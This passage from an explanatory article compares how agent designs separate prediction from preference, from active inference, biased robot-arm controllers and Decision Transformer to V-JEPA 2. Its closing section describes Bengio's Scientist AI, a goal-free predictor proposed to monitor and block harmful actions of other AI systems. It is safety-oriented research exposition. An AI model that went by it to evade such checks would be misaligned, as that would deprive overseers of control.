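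Going the other way can fail. In their example, there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other one 40% of the time:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Preferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Observation 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Let c be the preferred probability of state 1. For the preferences over states to match the preferences over observations, 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) must equal 0.8, so c = 2 and the preferred probability of state 2 is −1. These sum to one, but neither is a valid probability. Observation 1 appears 60% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2, so every preference over states gives it a preferred probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

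With more states, the compatible preferences are all the weighted averages of the columns of A. The delivery robot's preference for seeing a successful handover 90% of the time is compatible only because the robot can deliver to the well-lit desk, where the camera is never wrong. If it could deliver only to the unlit landing, where the camera misreports one outcome in five, the compatible range would be 0.2 to 0.8, which excludes 0.9.

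An agent with incompatible preferences can still work. If it scores policies only on observations, a policy that leads to state 1 has a risk of 0.105 nats and one that leads to state 2 has a risk of 0.382 nats. Both have the same ambiguity, so the agent chooses the policy that leads to state 1, which is as close to its target as it can get. Champion and colleagues make the same point about standard agents that store their probabilities in tables, which can plan well with preferences over either states or observations.

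Problems arise when designers use preferences over both states and observations in one agent, or assume that switching from one to the other leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. With the same noisy sensor, a valid preference of 0.9 for state 1 corresponds to a preference of 0.58 for observation 1. A policy that leaves the two states equally likely has a risk of 0.511 nats measured over states, but only 0.013 nats measured over observations. The designers want the same thing in both cases, but an agent that measures risk over observations has almost no reason to avoid that policy.

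Preferences over states are therefore safer, but they aren't always practical. In an agent that uses deep neural networks, the states are often codes the network has learned, and nobody can say which of them means "parcel delivered". Designers may have to write preferences over camera images instead. Champion and colleagues also leave open whether preferences an agent learns from experience stay compatible with its table A.

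The problem disappears when each state always produces its own unique observation. Risk over states then equals risk over observations, and designers can choose any preferences they like. Champion and colleagues take a defence of the single model from two 2023 papers by Friston and colleagues, which also applies in this setting. The defence starts from physics and considers systems with almost no random fluctuations, whose sensors are nearly free of noise. The different forms of expected free energy coincide for these systems. Ambiguity is also close to zero, but Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that agents seek situations where their observations are clear.

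In that work, the target is a steady state, the long-run pattern that a system keeps returning to. The marginal likelihood might then equal the target, because the way the system usually is is also the way it "should" be. For example, an animal that stays alive by keeping warm is warm most of the time. Champion and colleagues accept this as a special case, but point out that an active inference agent is not always in its steady state. A robot with a noisy camera is certainly not in its steady state on its first day or when it has just received a new address.

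### Back to a single inference problem

Scoring a forecast against a target gives up the single quantity that made the biased model attractive. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues try to recover it. They multiply the ordinary world model by a preference distribution over future states and by three further factors called *epistemic priors*. They prove that an agent minimising variational free energy for this product is minimising the expected free energy of its plans plus a penalty for moving its beliefs away from the world model's predictions.

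The three epistemic priors supply what the preference distribution cannot. The first favours plans that leave many future states possible, which provides the entropy part of risk. The second favours states that produce predictable observations, which accounts for ambiguity. The third favours observations from which the agent would learn about its own parameters, which accounts for novelty.

These priors are unusual because they depend on the distribution that inference is supposed to produce, whereas a prior is normally fixed before inference begins. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) handle this circularity by starting from an uninformative guess, calculating the priors from it, inferring a new distribution and repeating. They warn that this process may never converge. The 2026 version of the planning paper uses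 a different optimisation method and reports reliable convergence in every environment tested.

The April 2025 version contained no simulations. The 2026 version compares three objectives, in 200 episodes of each maze and 100 of the locked-door grid:

| Success rate | T-maze | Noisy maze | Grid with locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model and preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| With a correction for planning | 52% | 17% | 89% |
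| With epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |

In both mazes, only the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue. In the noisy maze, the agent with neither epistemic priors nor the planning correction always took a safe exit worth a third of the full reward. In the grid, which has no cue to visit, the epistemic priors did no better than the planning correction. The case for epistemic priors is therefore strong when the agent has to go out of its way for information, but weak when it will come across the information anyway.

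That planning correction addresses the problem behind the lift's 0.95. When an agent infers states and actions together from a biased model, it can settle on a favourable future that its actions can't ensure. Researchers call this *optimistic inference*. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) argue that the epistemic priors don't fully solve this problem and that an agent also needs the correction. The correction adds the uncertainty of the agent's actions in each state to the quantity it minimises, so that the policy it extracts can achieve the score it appears to have. In three grid worlds, agents with both additions did better than agents that lacked either. Waldeck adds another epistemic prior, for learning how states follow actions, and his method needs the same correction.

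Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues also show that the epistemic priors are exactly equivalent to a few entropy terms added to the objective. In this form, the world model and the preference distribution are the same as in ordinary planning by inference, and only the added terms are specific to active inference. Designers can therefore put preferences back into a single inference problem, but as a separate factor that they can replace without changing the transition probabilities. The agent needs the extra terms to keep that factor from distorting its plans.

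### Do these models contain desires?

The mathematical dispute has a philosophical counterpart. Everyday explanations of behaviour use both beliefs and desires. For example, someone opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. If active inference describes the mind with beliefs alone, it seems to leave out the desires that these explanations need.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) grants that minimising the mismatch between expectation and reality might unify much of cognitive science. But it argues that this idea leaves important parts of cognition and behaviour unexplained unless theorists distinguish belief-like states from desire-like ones. The case of a patient who wants to recover but expects not to supports this argument. A single probability of recovery cannot be both low enough to express the expectation and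 high enough to express the wish.

In *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022), Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer separate models of movement from models of decisions. In a model of movement, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and reflexes make the prediction come true, and they see no need to posit a desire. Models of decisions have a preference distribution, which they argue functions as desire even though it is formally called a prior belief. The outcomes with high probability are the things the agent wants, and how sharply the distribution favours them represents how much it wants them. They illustrate this by simulating an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and argue that the model can make everyday psychology more precise by distinguishing a drive for information from a drive for reward.

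Smith and colleagues have the stronger argument for agents like the delivery robot. Ten failed deliveries in a row would lower the robot's forecast but leave C unchanged. C therefore behaves like a desire, since a belief should change with the evidence. The robot can also represent the patient's predicament by giving the same outcome a probability of 0.1 in its forecast and 0.9 in C. But this defence requires the forecast and C to be separate distributions, so it doesn't support a model that has only one.

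C also differs from an ordinary desire. Someone who wants a parcel delivered is happy to learn that it will certainly arrive, but the robot with a preference of 0.9 scored certain success worse than a 95% chance of success.

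## What goes wrong when goals bias beliefs?

If designers put a goal inside an agent's world model, the agent may believe it is closer to the goal than it is. Robot arms controlled by active inference misjudged their own position in this way. Mixing goals with predictions in planners and sequence models causes a similar fault, where the agent acts as if chance events will turn out in its favour. Researchers analysed both faults between 2018 and 2022 and proposed fixes for each.

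### A robot arm's estimate of its own position

The delivery robot scores whole policies, but a robot arm has to adjust the torque of its motors continuously. The *active inference controller*, an early design for this job, keeps a belief about the position of each joint. It changes both the belief and the torque so as to reduce variational free energy. For one joint with one position sensor, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, write the free energy in a form equivalent to:

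F = ½ [(y − μ)² / v + (μ′ − (g − μ))² / w] + a constant

Here y is the sensor reading, μ the believed position, μ′ the believed velocity and g the goal. The variances v and w set how much noise the model allows in the sensor and in the joint's movement. The first term penalises a belief that disagrees with the sensor. The second term ought to describe how the joint moves, and the designers have put the goal in it. It penalises any belief that doesn't match a joint moving towards g at a speed proportional to the distance left.

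The belief settles where the derivative of F with respect to μ is zero:

−(y − μ) / v + (μ′ − g + μ) / w = 0

Solving for μ gives:

μ = (w × y + v × g − v × μ′) / (v + w)

Apart from the velocity term, the belief is a weighted average of the sensor reading and the goal. The noisier the designers assume the sensor is, the more weight the goal gets. The belief is accurate only when the arm has reached the goal.

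Baioumy and colleagues check the formula in a simulation where an obstacle blocks a two-joint arm. The first joint's sensor reads −0.355 radians, the goal is −0.2, both variances are 1 and the believed velocity is 0.053 radians per second:

μ = (−0.355 − 0.2 − 0.053) / 2 = −0.304

The simulated belief converges to the same value, which places the joint about 0.05 radians (three degrees) closer to the goal than the sensor reading does. The controller's velocity estimate also remains nonzero, although the obstacle is holding the joint in place.

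The delivery robot doesn't have this problem, because C plays no part in its estimate of the current state. In the arm, however, the bias produces the movement. The controller keeps changing the torque as long as the sensor reading differs from the belief, with a similar term for velocity. If the belief always matched the reading, the goal would have no effect on the motors.

*Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) adds a time constant that lets designers adjust how strongly the goal biases the belief. At one extreme, the goal has no influence, and the estimator is an ordinary filter that tracks the arm without steering it. At the other, the belief equals the goal, and the design becomes a PI controller, a standard industrial method that reacts to present and accumulated error. Between the two, more bias makes the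 control more forceful, and too much makes the arm overshoot and oscillate. An engineer therefore can't tune the arm's movement without also changing how accurately it estimates its position.

### False fault alarms

A biased estimate may do little harm if only the motors use it, but other functions of the robot often depend on it too, such as learning how noisy a sensor is. The free energy is lowest when the sensor's estimated variance equals (y − μ)², the squared gap between reading and belief. For the blocked joint, with the belief held at −0.304, that gives a standard deviation of 0.051 radians even if the sensor is perfect. The learned value therefore includes both the sensor's noise and the bias from the goal.

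Fault detection has the same weakness. A common method compares each sensor reading with the reading the belief predicts, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, point out that in the standard controller this difference depends on the goal. Suppose a joint is resting at its goal of −0.2 radians when an operator changes the goal to −0.6. If we ignore velocity and assume equal variances, the belief moves towards −0.4 while the sensor still correctly reads −0.2. The sensor then appears to be wrong by 0.2 radians, which is 200 times the standard deviation of the joint sensor noise in the paper's simulations (0.001 radians).

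The paper plots the difference for an arm that visits three points in turn. The difference rises sharply when the goal changes, even though no sensor is faulty. A collision can have the same effect because it also keeps the arm away from its goal. An earlier fault detector for this controller avoided the problem by using a very loose threshold, but the tighter threshold needed to catch small faults would produce many false alarms. That conclusion rests on the size of the jumps in the plot, since the paper doesn't measure how often false alarms occur.

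A false alarm can also affect the arm's behaviour, because the recovery procedure sets the suspect sensor's precision to zero, which makes the controller ignore it. A robot that has just received a new goal could therefore stop using a working sensor.

### Moving the goal to the action distribution

The repair in both papers is to take the goal out of the distribution over states and put it in a distribution over actions. The new model has three factors:

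p(x, u, y) = p(u | x) × p(y | x) × p(x)

The state is x, the action is u and the observation is y. The first factor now contains the goal, as a rule for which torque to apply in each state. The last factor contains an ordinary prediction of the state, which the controller calculates from the joint's last estimated position and velocity. When the estimate settles, it is a weighted average again:

belief = (w × sensor reading + v × predicted state) / (v + w)

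The predicted state has replaced the goal. If a joint has stopped at −0.355 radians, the prediction and the belief are both −0.355, regardless of where the operator wants the joint to go.

The goal could still affect the belief through p(u | x), which links states and actions. Baioumy and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that it doesn't, because the action settles on exactly the torque that the rule recommends and the error in that factor drops to zero. The 2022 paper also proposes optional extras, such as a penalty on large torques. With such a penalty, the action settles on a different torque, the error is no longer zero, and the goal again has some influence on the belief under the formula unless the designers block that path.

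With an unbiased estimate, designers can set the fault threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept. If they choose 1%, a healthy set of readings has at most a 1% chance of crossing it. To find out which sensor has failed, the controller runs two more estimates, one from the joint sensors and one from the camera, so that a fault in one source doesn't affect the estimate from the other.

In the 2021 simulation, a joint sensor froze after eight seconds. The controller recovered within 60 milliseconds, and the first joint ended 0.0027 radians from its target, compared with 0.167 radians without recovery. When the camera slipped out of alignment, recovery reduced that joint's final error from 0.0173 to 0.0002 radians. These tests used only the unbiased controller, so they show that its detector works but not how much worse the standard controller would have done.

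The 2022 paper compares the two controllers directly. Each performed 100 simulated reaching tasks, with and without an obstacle that blocked the arm at a random moment for one to three seconds.

| Average over 100 tasks | Standard, no collision | Unbiased, no collision | Standard, with collision | Unbiased, with collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in believed position (radians) | 0.042 | 0.000443 | 0.1695 | 0.000492 |
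| Overshoot | 0.12% | 8.44% | 43.90% | 11.65% |
| Settling time (seconds) | 3.70 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 5.86 |
| Final distance from target (radians) | 0.0000282 | 0.0058 | 0.0000607 | 0.0053 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the goal distorted the belief. With collisions, the standard controller's error in believed position was nearly ten degrees, about 340 times the unbiased controller's. Collisions had little effect on the unbiased controller's estimate.

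The overshoot figures are harder to interpret. While the obstacle holds the arm, the standard controller keeps adding torque, and when the obstacle is removed, the accumulated torque throws the arm past its target. This problem, called *integrator windup*, could also affect an ordinary PI controller with a perfect estimate of its position. The unbiased controller overshoots less partly because its designers can limit the accumulated torque separately. The drop in overshoot from 43.9% to 11.65% therefore results from the whole redesign, and removing the bias may account for only some of it.

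On undisturbed tasks, the standard controller settled faster than the unbiased one, hardly overshot and finished closer to the target. It also finished closer when there were collisions. The unbiased controller's final error was only about a third of a degree, and Baioumy and colleagues say tuning can make it converge faster, but their results don't show that accurate beliefs always produce better movement.

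Both controllers also ran on a real seven-joint arm. The intended application was a supermarket robot that handles fruit and vegetables. When a person pushed the arm or held it away from its position, the standard controller overshot badly on release, but the unbiased one did not. The standard controller also never caught up with a moving target, partly because it accepts only a target position, while the unbiased controller can also follow a target velocity.

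### Can biased perception be useful?

The robot arm is an example of biased perception serving action, an idea that Millidge and colleagues associate with active inference. The arm's belief is a moving set-point slightly ahead of the joint, and the torque pulls the joint towards it. Predicted sensations play the same role in Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer's account of how people raise an arm. On this view, −0.304 radians is a command, so it should not be judged as a measurement. The standard controller's results on undisturbed tasks also fit this defence of biased beliefs.

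The defence is convincing as long as the biased belief is used only to drive the motors. A fault detector needs an accurate estimate of the joint's position, and so does a procedure that learns how noisy the sensors are. If designers keep the biased belief for the motors and add an accurate one for everything else, they have separated the forecast from the target again. Baioumy and colleagues still consider this active inference. They attribute the flaws to how engineers built the standard controller, and their own version still computes its state estimates and actions by minimising free energy.

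### Assuming success

An agent with a perfectly accurate world model can still make a biased forecast when it chooses an action. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows how this happens in control as inference, which picks actions by assuming that behaviour was optimal and working backwards. The method works as intended when the results of actions are certain, but when they involve chance, assuming success also makes the agent overestimate the probability of good outcomes.

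Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble wins with probability 0.1, earning a reward of 0, and otherwise earns −5. The safe action always earns −3. The gamble's expected reward is 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so the safe action is better on average.

Taking exponentials of the rewards, as before, gives each option's probability of counting as optimal:

gamble: 0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.106

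safe action: e⁻³ ≈ 0.050

If the agent initially favoured neither option, it now chooses the gamble with probability 0.106 / (0.106 + 0.050), or about 68%. Winning accounts for 0.100 of the gamble's 0.106, so the agent believes it will win with probability 0.94, when the true probability is 0.1. The same calculation raised the delivery robot's forecast for the lift from 0.7 to 0.95. That did no harm while the robot was considering only one policy, but here the inflated probability changes the agent's choice.

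Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it had some control over chance. The agent may plan with better odds than the true ones, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the difference. In the gamble, it plans with a 0.94 chance of winning, which makes its expected reward −0.286. The penalty is the KL divergence from the planned odds to the true odds, which is 1.958. Subtracting this penalty from the expected reward gives the gamble a value of −2.24, better than the safe action's −3.

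Very bad outcomes have almost no influence on this value. If the loss were −5,000 instead of −5, the agent would still choose the gamble about 67% of the time, because the winning outcome contributes nearly all of the total either way. Doubling every reward in the original problem increases the probability of gambling from 68% to about 98%.

Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action) fixed, as Millidge and colleagues also do. The gamble's value is then its expected reward of −4.5, so the agent gives the gamble a weight of e⁻⁴·⁵ ≈ 0.011 and the safe action a weight of e⁻³ ≈ 0.050. It takes the safe action about 82% of the time. Doubling the rewards now increases this to 95%, so the agent becomes more careful when the stakes are higher.

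| | Value of gamble | Value of safe action | Chance of choosing the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | −2.24 | −3 | 32% |
| Dynamics held fixed | −4.5 | −3 | 82% |

The repaired agent still gambles 18% of the time, because the method also rewards it for varying its actions. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (2025) lists this as one of the repair's drawbacks and notes that methods that hold the dynamics fixed can produce overly random policies. It also cites the risk-seeking that Levine described seven years earlier as a known effect. Its approach uses the link between inference and reinforcement learning to train agents on an objective that explicitly accounts for risk.

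### Asking a sequence model for a high return

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying actions itself. Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from sequences of states, actions and *returns*, meaning the total reward still to come, to predict the next action. To use it, engineers enter the return they want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an episode to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt.

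The same input therefore has two meanings. During training it records the reward an episode earned, and in use it is a request for a reward. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) gives the two quantities different symbols to avoid confusion. Requesting a high reward can go wrong because the model learned what people or programs had done in episodes that turned out well, some of them by luck.

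Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with three actions. Two are gambles and the third always earns 1. One of the gambles earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The data come from a policy that picks each action equally often. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the sure action and one-third used that gamble. A model that has learned this perfectly will gamble one time in three when someone asks it for a return of 1, and its average return will be:

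⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data doesn't help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. Selecting only episodes with a return of 1 leaves out every episode in which the gamble fails.

They also prove when a request is safe. Suppose the model has learned the data perfectly and the requested outcome occurs in the data. The model can then achieve that outcome reliably if and only if knowing the outcome would not change the probability of any state, given what happened before and which actions the agent took. The sure action meets this condition, but the gamble does not, because knowing that the return was 1 raises its chance of winning from a half to certainty. Levine's repair imposes essentially the same condition on a planner.

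Most standard tests for offline reinforcement learning didn't reveal the problem because they used simulated walking robots and Atari games, which involve little or no chance. Paster and colleagues built three tests that involve chance: the gambling problem, Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes can't play in the right-hand column, and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. They compared a Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the expected value of actions, and with their own fix, ESPER. The best possible average score in each test is 1.

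| Best average score | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning solves the gambling problem from the same recorded data, so the fault comes from conditioning on returns, not from learning offline. Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's table gives 0.80, while its text puts the score at no more than 0.2. ESPER is ahead on either figure, but the size of its lead is unclear. In the game 2048, training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference to Decision Transformer's performance.

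ESPER replaces the recorded return of each episode with the average return for its cluster. One neural network assigns episodes to clusters, and a second is trained to predict the next state using the cluster label. The first is trained to produce labels that don't help with this prediction but are still informative about the agent's actions, so episodes in a cluster differ mainly in luck. In the gambling problem, every episode that used the −2.5 gamble then counts as −2.5, including the wins, and a request for a return of 1 matches only episodes that used the sure action. The method depends on a reasonably good model of how states follow actions, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training is sensitive to the settings.

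Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER ignores chance in the rewards and can merge two very different behaviours that earn the same on average. In their example, one action earns 100 with probability 0.01 and another always earns 10. An agent asked for 100 chooses the first action, which earns 1 on average.

Other researchers had tried to limit how much information about the future the model receives. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't work, because such a limit doesn't distinguish the agent's own later actions from luck. A limit strict enough to remove information about luck also removes information about the actions.

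Yang and colleagues replace the requested return with a learned code that summarises an episode. The code may contain information about what the agent did, but it must add no information about the next reward or state once the history and current action are known. Training encourages this condition with a penalty but does not enforce it exactly. They prove that a policy that meets the condition will, on average, achieve the return predicted from its code, and they report much better results than Decision Transformer where rewards and transitions are highly random.

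This method draws many possible codes, estimates the average return of each and uses the one with the highest estimate, instead of giving the model a target return of 100. It therefore has to predict the average return of each kind of behaviour, which Decision Transformer did not need to do.

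## How do other agent designs separate prediction from preference?

Operators who give an agent a new goal want it to keep what it has learned about the world, so one way to compare designs is to check whether people can change the agent's preferences without retraining its predictor. They can do this with an active inference agent that keeps its preferences in a separate C array. Other designs allow it to very different degrees, mostly because their predictors learn to predict different things.

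### Matching an ideal distribution

The closest relative of active inference is *fully probabilistic design*, which the Czech control theorist Miroslav Kárný proposed in the 1990s. It also uses a KL divergence to compare two distributions, here over the *closed loop*, meaning the states of the environment together with the agent's actions. The first is the distribution that a given policy (here a rule for choosing actions, as in reinforcement learning) would produce. The second is an *ideal* distribution, which describes how the designers want the loop to behave. The agent uses the policy that brings the first distribution closest to the second.

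At each time step, the closed-loop distribution is a product of two factors:

(probability of the next state, given the state and action) × (probability of the action, given the state)

The first factor is the world model, and the second is the policy, the only part the agent can choose. The ideal distribution has the same two factors. *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020) explains that designers use the first to describe the dynamics they want and the second to specify which actions they prefer. *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control* (2019) uses the second for constraints on the controls. C alone cannot represent either factor.

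There is exactly one best policy, and *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (2026) gives a formula for it. For a single decision, it amounts to:

probability of an action ∝ ideal probability of the action × exp(−KL from predicted to ideal outcomes)

If the agent has several decisions to make, it works backwards from the last one and adds the expected cost of later steps to the divergence.

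For the delivery robot's three options, with an ideal probability of 0.9 for success and equal ideal probabilities for the actions, the formula gives the same probabilities as active inference did at a precision of one, including 0.359 for the ramp. If the designers want to keep the ramp free for wheelchair users, they can lower its ideal probability to 0.1 and give the other two actions 0.45 each. The ramp's probability then drops to 0.111, but the robot still believes that the ramp works 95% of the time.

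So this design passes the test, although the agent has to recalculate its policy. However, the ideal needs a probability for everything in the model, including things nobody cares about, such as the battery's temperature. Designers can copy the world model's probabilities for the temperature into the ideal, so that the temperature adds nothing to the divergence. But then part of the preference is a copy of a prediction, and somebody has to update it whenever the robot learns more about its battery.

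*KL control*, a related method, has more than one definition. Da Costa and colleagues use the name for an agent that minimises only risk. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) uses it for a method that adds a separate cost to the divergence and assumes that the agent can choose the next state directly. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, the reference distribution represents the passengers' preferred routes and the cost depends on road conditions. If the passengers' distribution gives one road 0.8 and another 0.2, and roadworks add a cost of 2 to the first, the car takes the first road with probability 0.8e⁻² / (0.8e⁻² + 0.2), or about 0.35.

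Choosing the next state directly is reasonable for a car at a junction, but it would be a mistake for the delivery robot, which would plan as if it could choose whether the lift came. Planners that assume success make the same mistake in a different notation. In another version, which Emanuel Todorov developed in the 2000s, the reference distribution describes how the system would behave if the agent left it alone. The reference is then a prediction, and only the cost function expresses a preference. Anyone who wants to change the goal of a KL control system therefore must first find out which kind of reference it uses.

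### Counting the outcomes that matter

Writing a complete ideal distribution is a lot of work if the designers care about only two or three things. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto et al., 2017) describes an agent for which engineers instead choose a list of *features*, such as deliveries and collisions. For each policy, the agent learns the expected total of each feature, usually counting later events for less. These totals are called *successor features*. The preference is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a policy's score is the weighted sum of its totals.

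Suppose a fast policy leads to three deliveries and one collision per shift, and a cautious one to two deliveries and no collisions:

| Weights (delivery, collision) | Fast policy (3, 1) | Cautious policy (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 1 | 2 |

Changing one number reverses the robot's choice, and the robot needs no new experience. The two policies tie when the penalty for a collision equals the reward for one delivery. Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation and a simulated robot arm, where agents reused what they had learned under earlier rewards.

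This passes about as cleanly as any design does, but only within limits the designers set earlier. If they left noise out of the list of features, no choice of weights can make the robot quieter. Expected totals also don't show how collisions are spread across shifts. One collision every shift and ten collisions in one shift out of ten both give an expected total of one per shift, so the weights cannot treat them differently.

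The old preference also affects which policies the agent has. The agent learns successor features for policies it acquired because they did well under earlier weights. A third policy with totals of (2.4, 0.1) would score 2.35 under the first weights, which is worse than the fast policy, but 2.2 under the second weights, which is better than both other policies. A robot trained only on the first weights may never have learned this third policy.

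### Dreamer and MuZero

Model-based reinforcement learning agents learn to predict the results of their actions, then use those predictions to choose what to do. Two examples that use neural networks are Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, and MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020. Their results on the test are nearly opposite.

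Dreamer compresses each camera image into a compact state. Its world model predicts the next state for a given action, and predicts the image and the reward from each state. An *actor* network, which picks actions, and a *critic* network, which estimates future reward, then train on episodes that the world model simulates. If the operators change the reward, they can keep the part of the world model that predicts the next state. They can calculate the new reward for old recordings, retrain the small network that predicts it, and then train the actor and critic again on simulated episodes.

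Sekar and colleagues (2020) came close to running this test in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent controlled simulated bodies, exploring without any reward and building a world model from what it saw. It received a task only afterwards, learned it inside the world model, and performed almost as well as an agent trained with the reward from the start.

Ordinary Dreamer training separates prediction from preference less strictly. Errors in predicting the reward also adjust the network that produces the compact states, so the reward has some influence on what information those states keep. Training builds the preference fully into the actor and critic, so if the reward predictor is replaced, the agent pursues the old goal until they are retrained.

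MuZero's model predicts the reward, the *value* (the reward still to come) and the actions that its search will favour. It does not predict images. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. It matched DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and it set records on Atari games.

All three predictions depend on the reward. If a delivery robot trained this way were rewarded only for deliveries, nothing in its training would make its internal state record how loud it was. An operator who later wanted to penalise noise could not just replace the reward predictor, because the state might not contain that information. The value and action predictions, which the search relies on, would also still be tuned to the old goal.

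MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and policies, which arguably makes it more efficient than Dreamer's. Dreamer uses much of its capacity to reconstruct images, including details that are irrelevant to any goal. For a game whose rules for winning will never change, there is little reason to train a model that could serve other goals. This argument is weaker for a robot whose operators expect to change its goals.

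### Planning towards a picture

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a predictor that forecasts a learned summary of the next observation, without reproducing every pixel and without any reward. Preferences go into a *cost module* with two parts: an *intrinsic cost*, which engineers fix in advance, and a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for actions whose predicted results have a low total cost.

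In principle, this design separates the world model from the preference, but not the critic, whose estimates combine the preference with a forecast. Another module, the *configurator*, adjusts perception and the world model to suit the current task. That may save effort, but it lets the goal influence the predictions.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a simpler version and ran it on real robots. They first trained a video encoder, a network that turns each frame into a grid of numbers, on more than a million hours of video and a set of still images. Then they froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm to train a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the encoding of the next frame from the robot's action.

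The operator specifies the preference as a photograph of the goal. The encoder that processes the camera's pictures also converts this photograph to numbers. A plan's score is the total absolute difference between the predicted encoding and the photograph's encoding, so lower scores are better. The planner tries hundreds of random action sequences, shifts its sampling towards the best ones and repeats. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture and the planner starts again. The operator can change the goal by supplying another photograph, without retraining any network.

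The separation also affected the training data: the recordings carried no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts. A network that only has to learn what follows an action can learn as much from a failed grasp as from a successful one, whereas a robot that learns by imitation has to be more careful about which examples it copies.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions and also accepts a goal image. They tested both models in two labs, with ten trials per task in each lab. None of the robot recordings came from these labs' robots.

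| Average success rate | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results show that a robot can pursue a replaceable goal using a predictor trained without rewards. The separation may not explain the lead over Octo, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data. The quality of the predictor matters too. When Assran and colleagues planned in the same way with Cosmos, a video generation model, choosing each action took four minutes instead of 16 seconds, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

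People also did some of the planning. For pick-and-place, the robot received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and it switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test of the score, it was lowest for a movement in the right direction but about half as large as the correct one.

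A more basic objection is that a photograph is a poor way to specify what people want. It can show a parcel on a desk, but not that the robot should avoid bumping into anybody while delivering it, and the score depends only on the last predicted frame. The photograph also includes details the operator doesn't care about, which will affect the plan if they affect the encoding. Assran and colleagues accept that language would often be more natural and propose connecting the world model to a language model. That would let people state richer goals, but the way their words were translated into a goal would then depend on another trained network.

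*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, presents V-JEPA 2 as part of a shift from models that reconstruct every detail to models that learn which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. Nobody has to state a preference to train the encoder, but what it treats as relevant limits later goals, because they can't refer to anything it leaves out of its summary.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

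Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues separate prediction from preference for safety, whereas the designs above do so to let an agent act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose *Scientist AI*, a very capable predictor that would not act or want anything. They divide agency into three parts (intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness) and try to keep only intelligence. The predictor could then help scientists or check the proposed actions of other AI systems.

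Human-written text expresses many goals, and a model trained to continue it may learn to imitate them. The proposed remedy is to label the training data so that a claim counts as evidence that somebody made it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is recorded as a statement by the company. The predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

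*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also requires training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers once people use them. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Events after deployment may enter the training data for a later model, but they may not feed back into the current one.

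Designers put the preferences in ordinary, inspectable program code around the predictor. They describe a harmful event in words and set a threshold. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates the probability p of the harm with and without it. The system withholds the answer or action if it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least the threshold.

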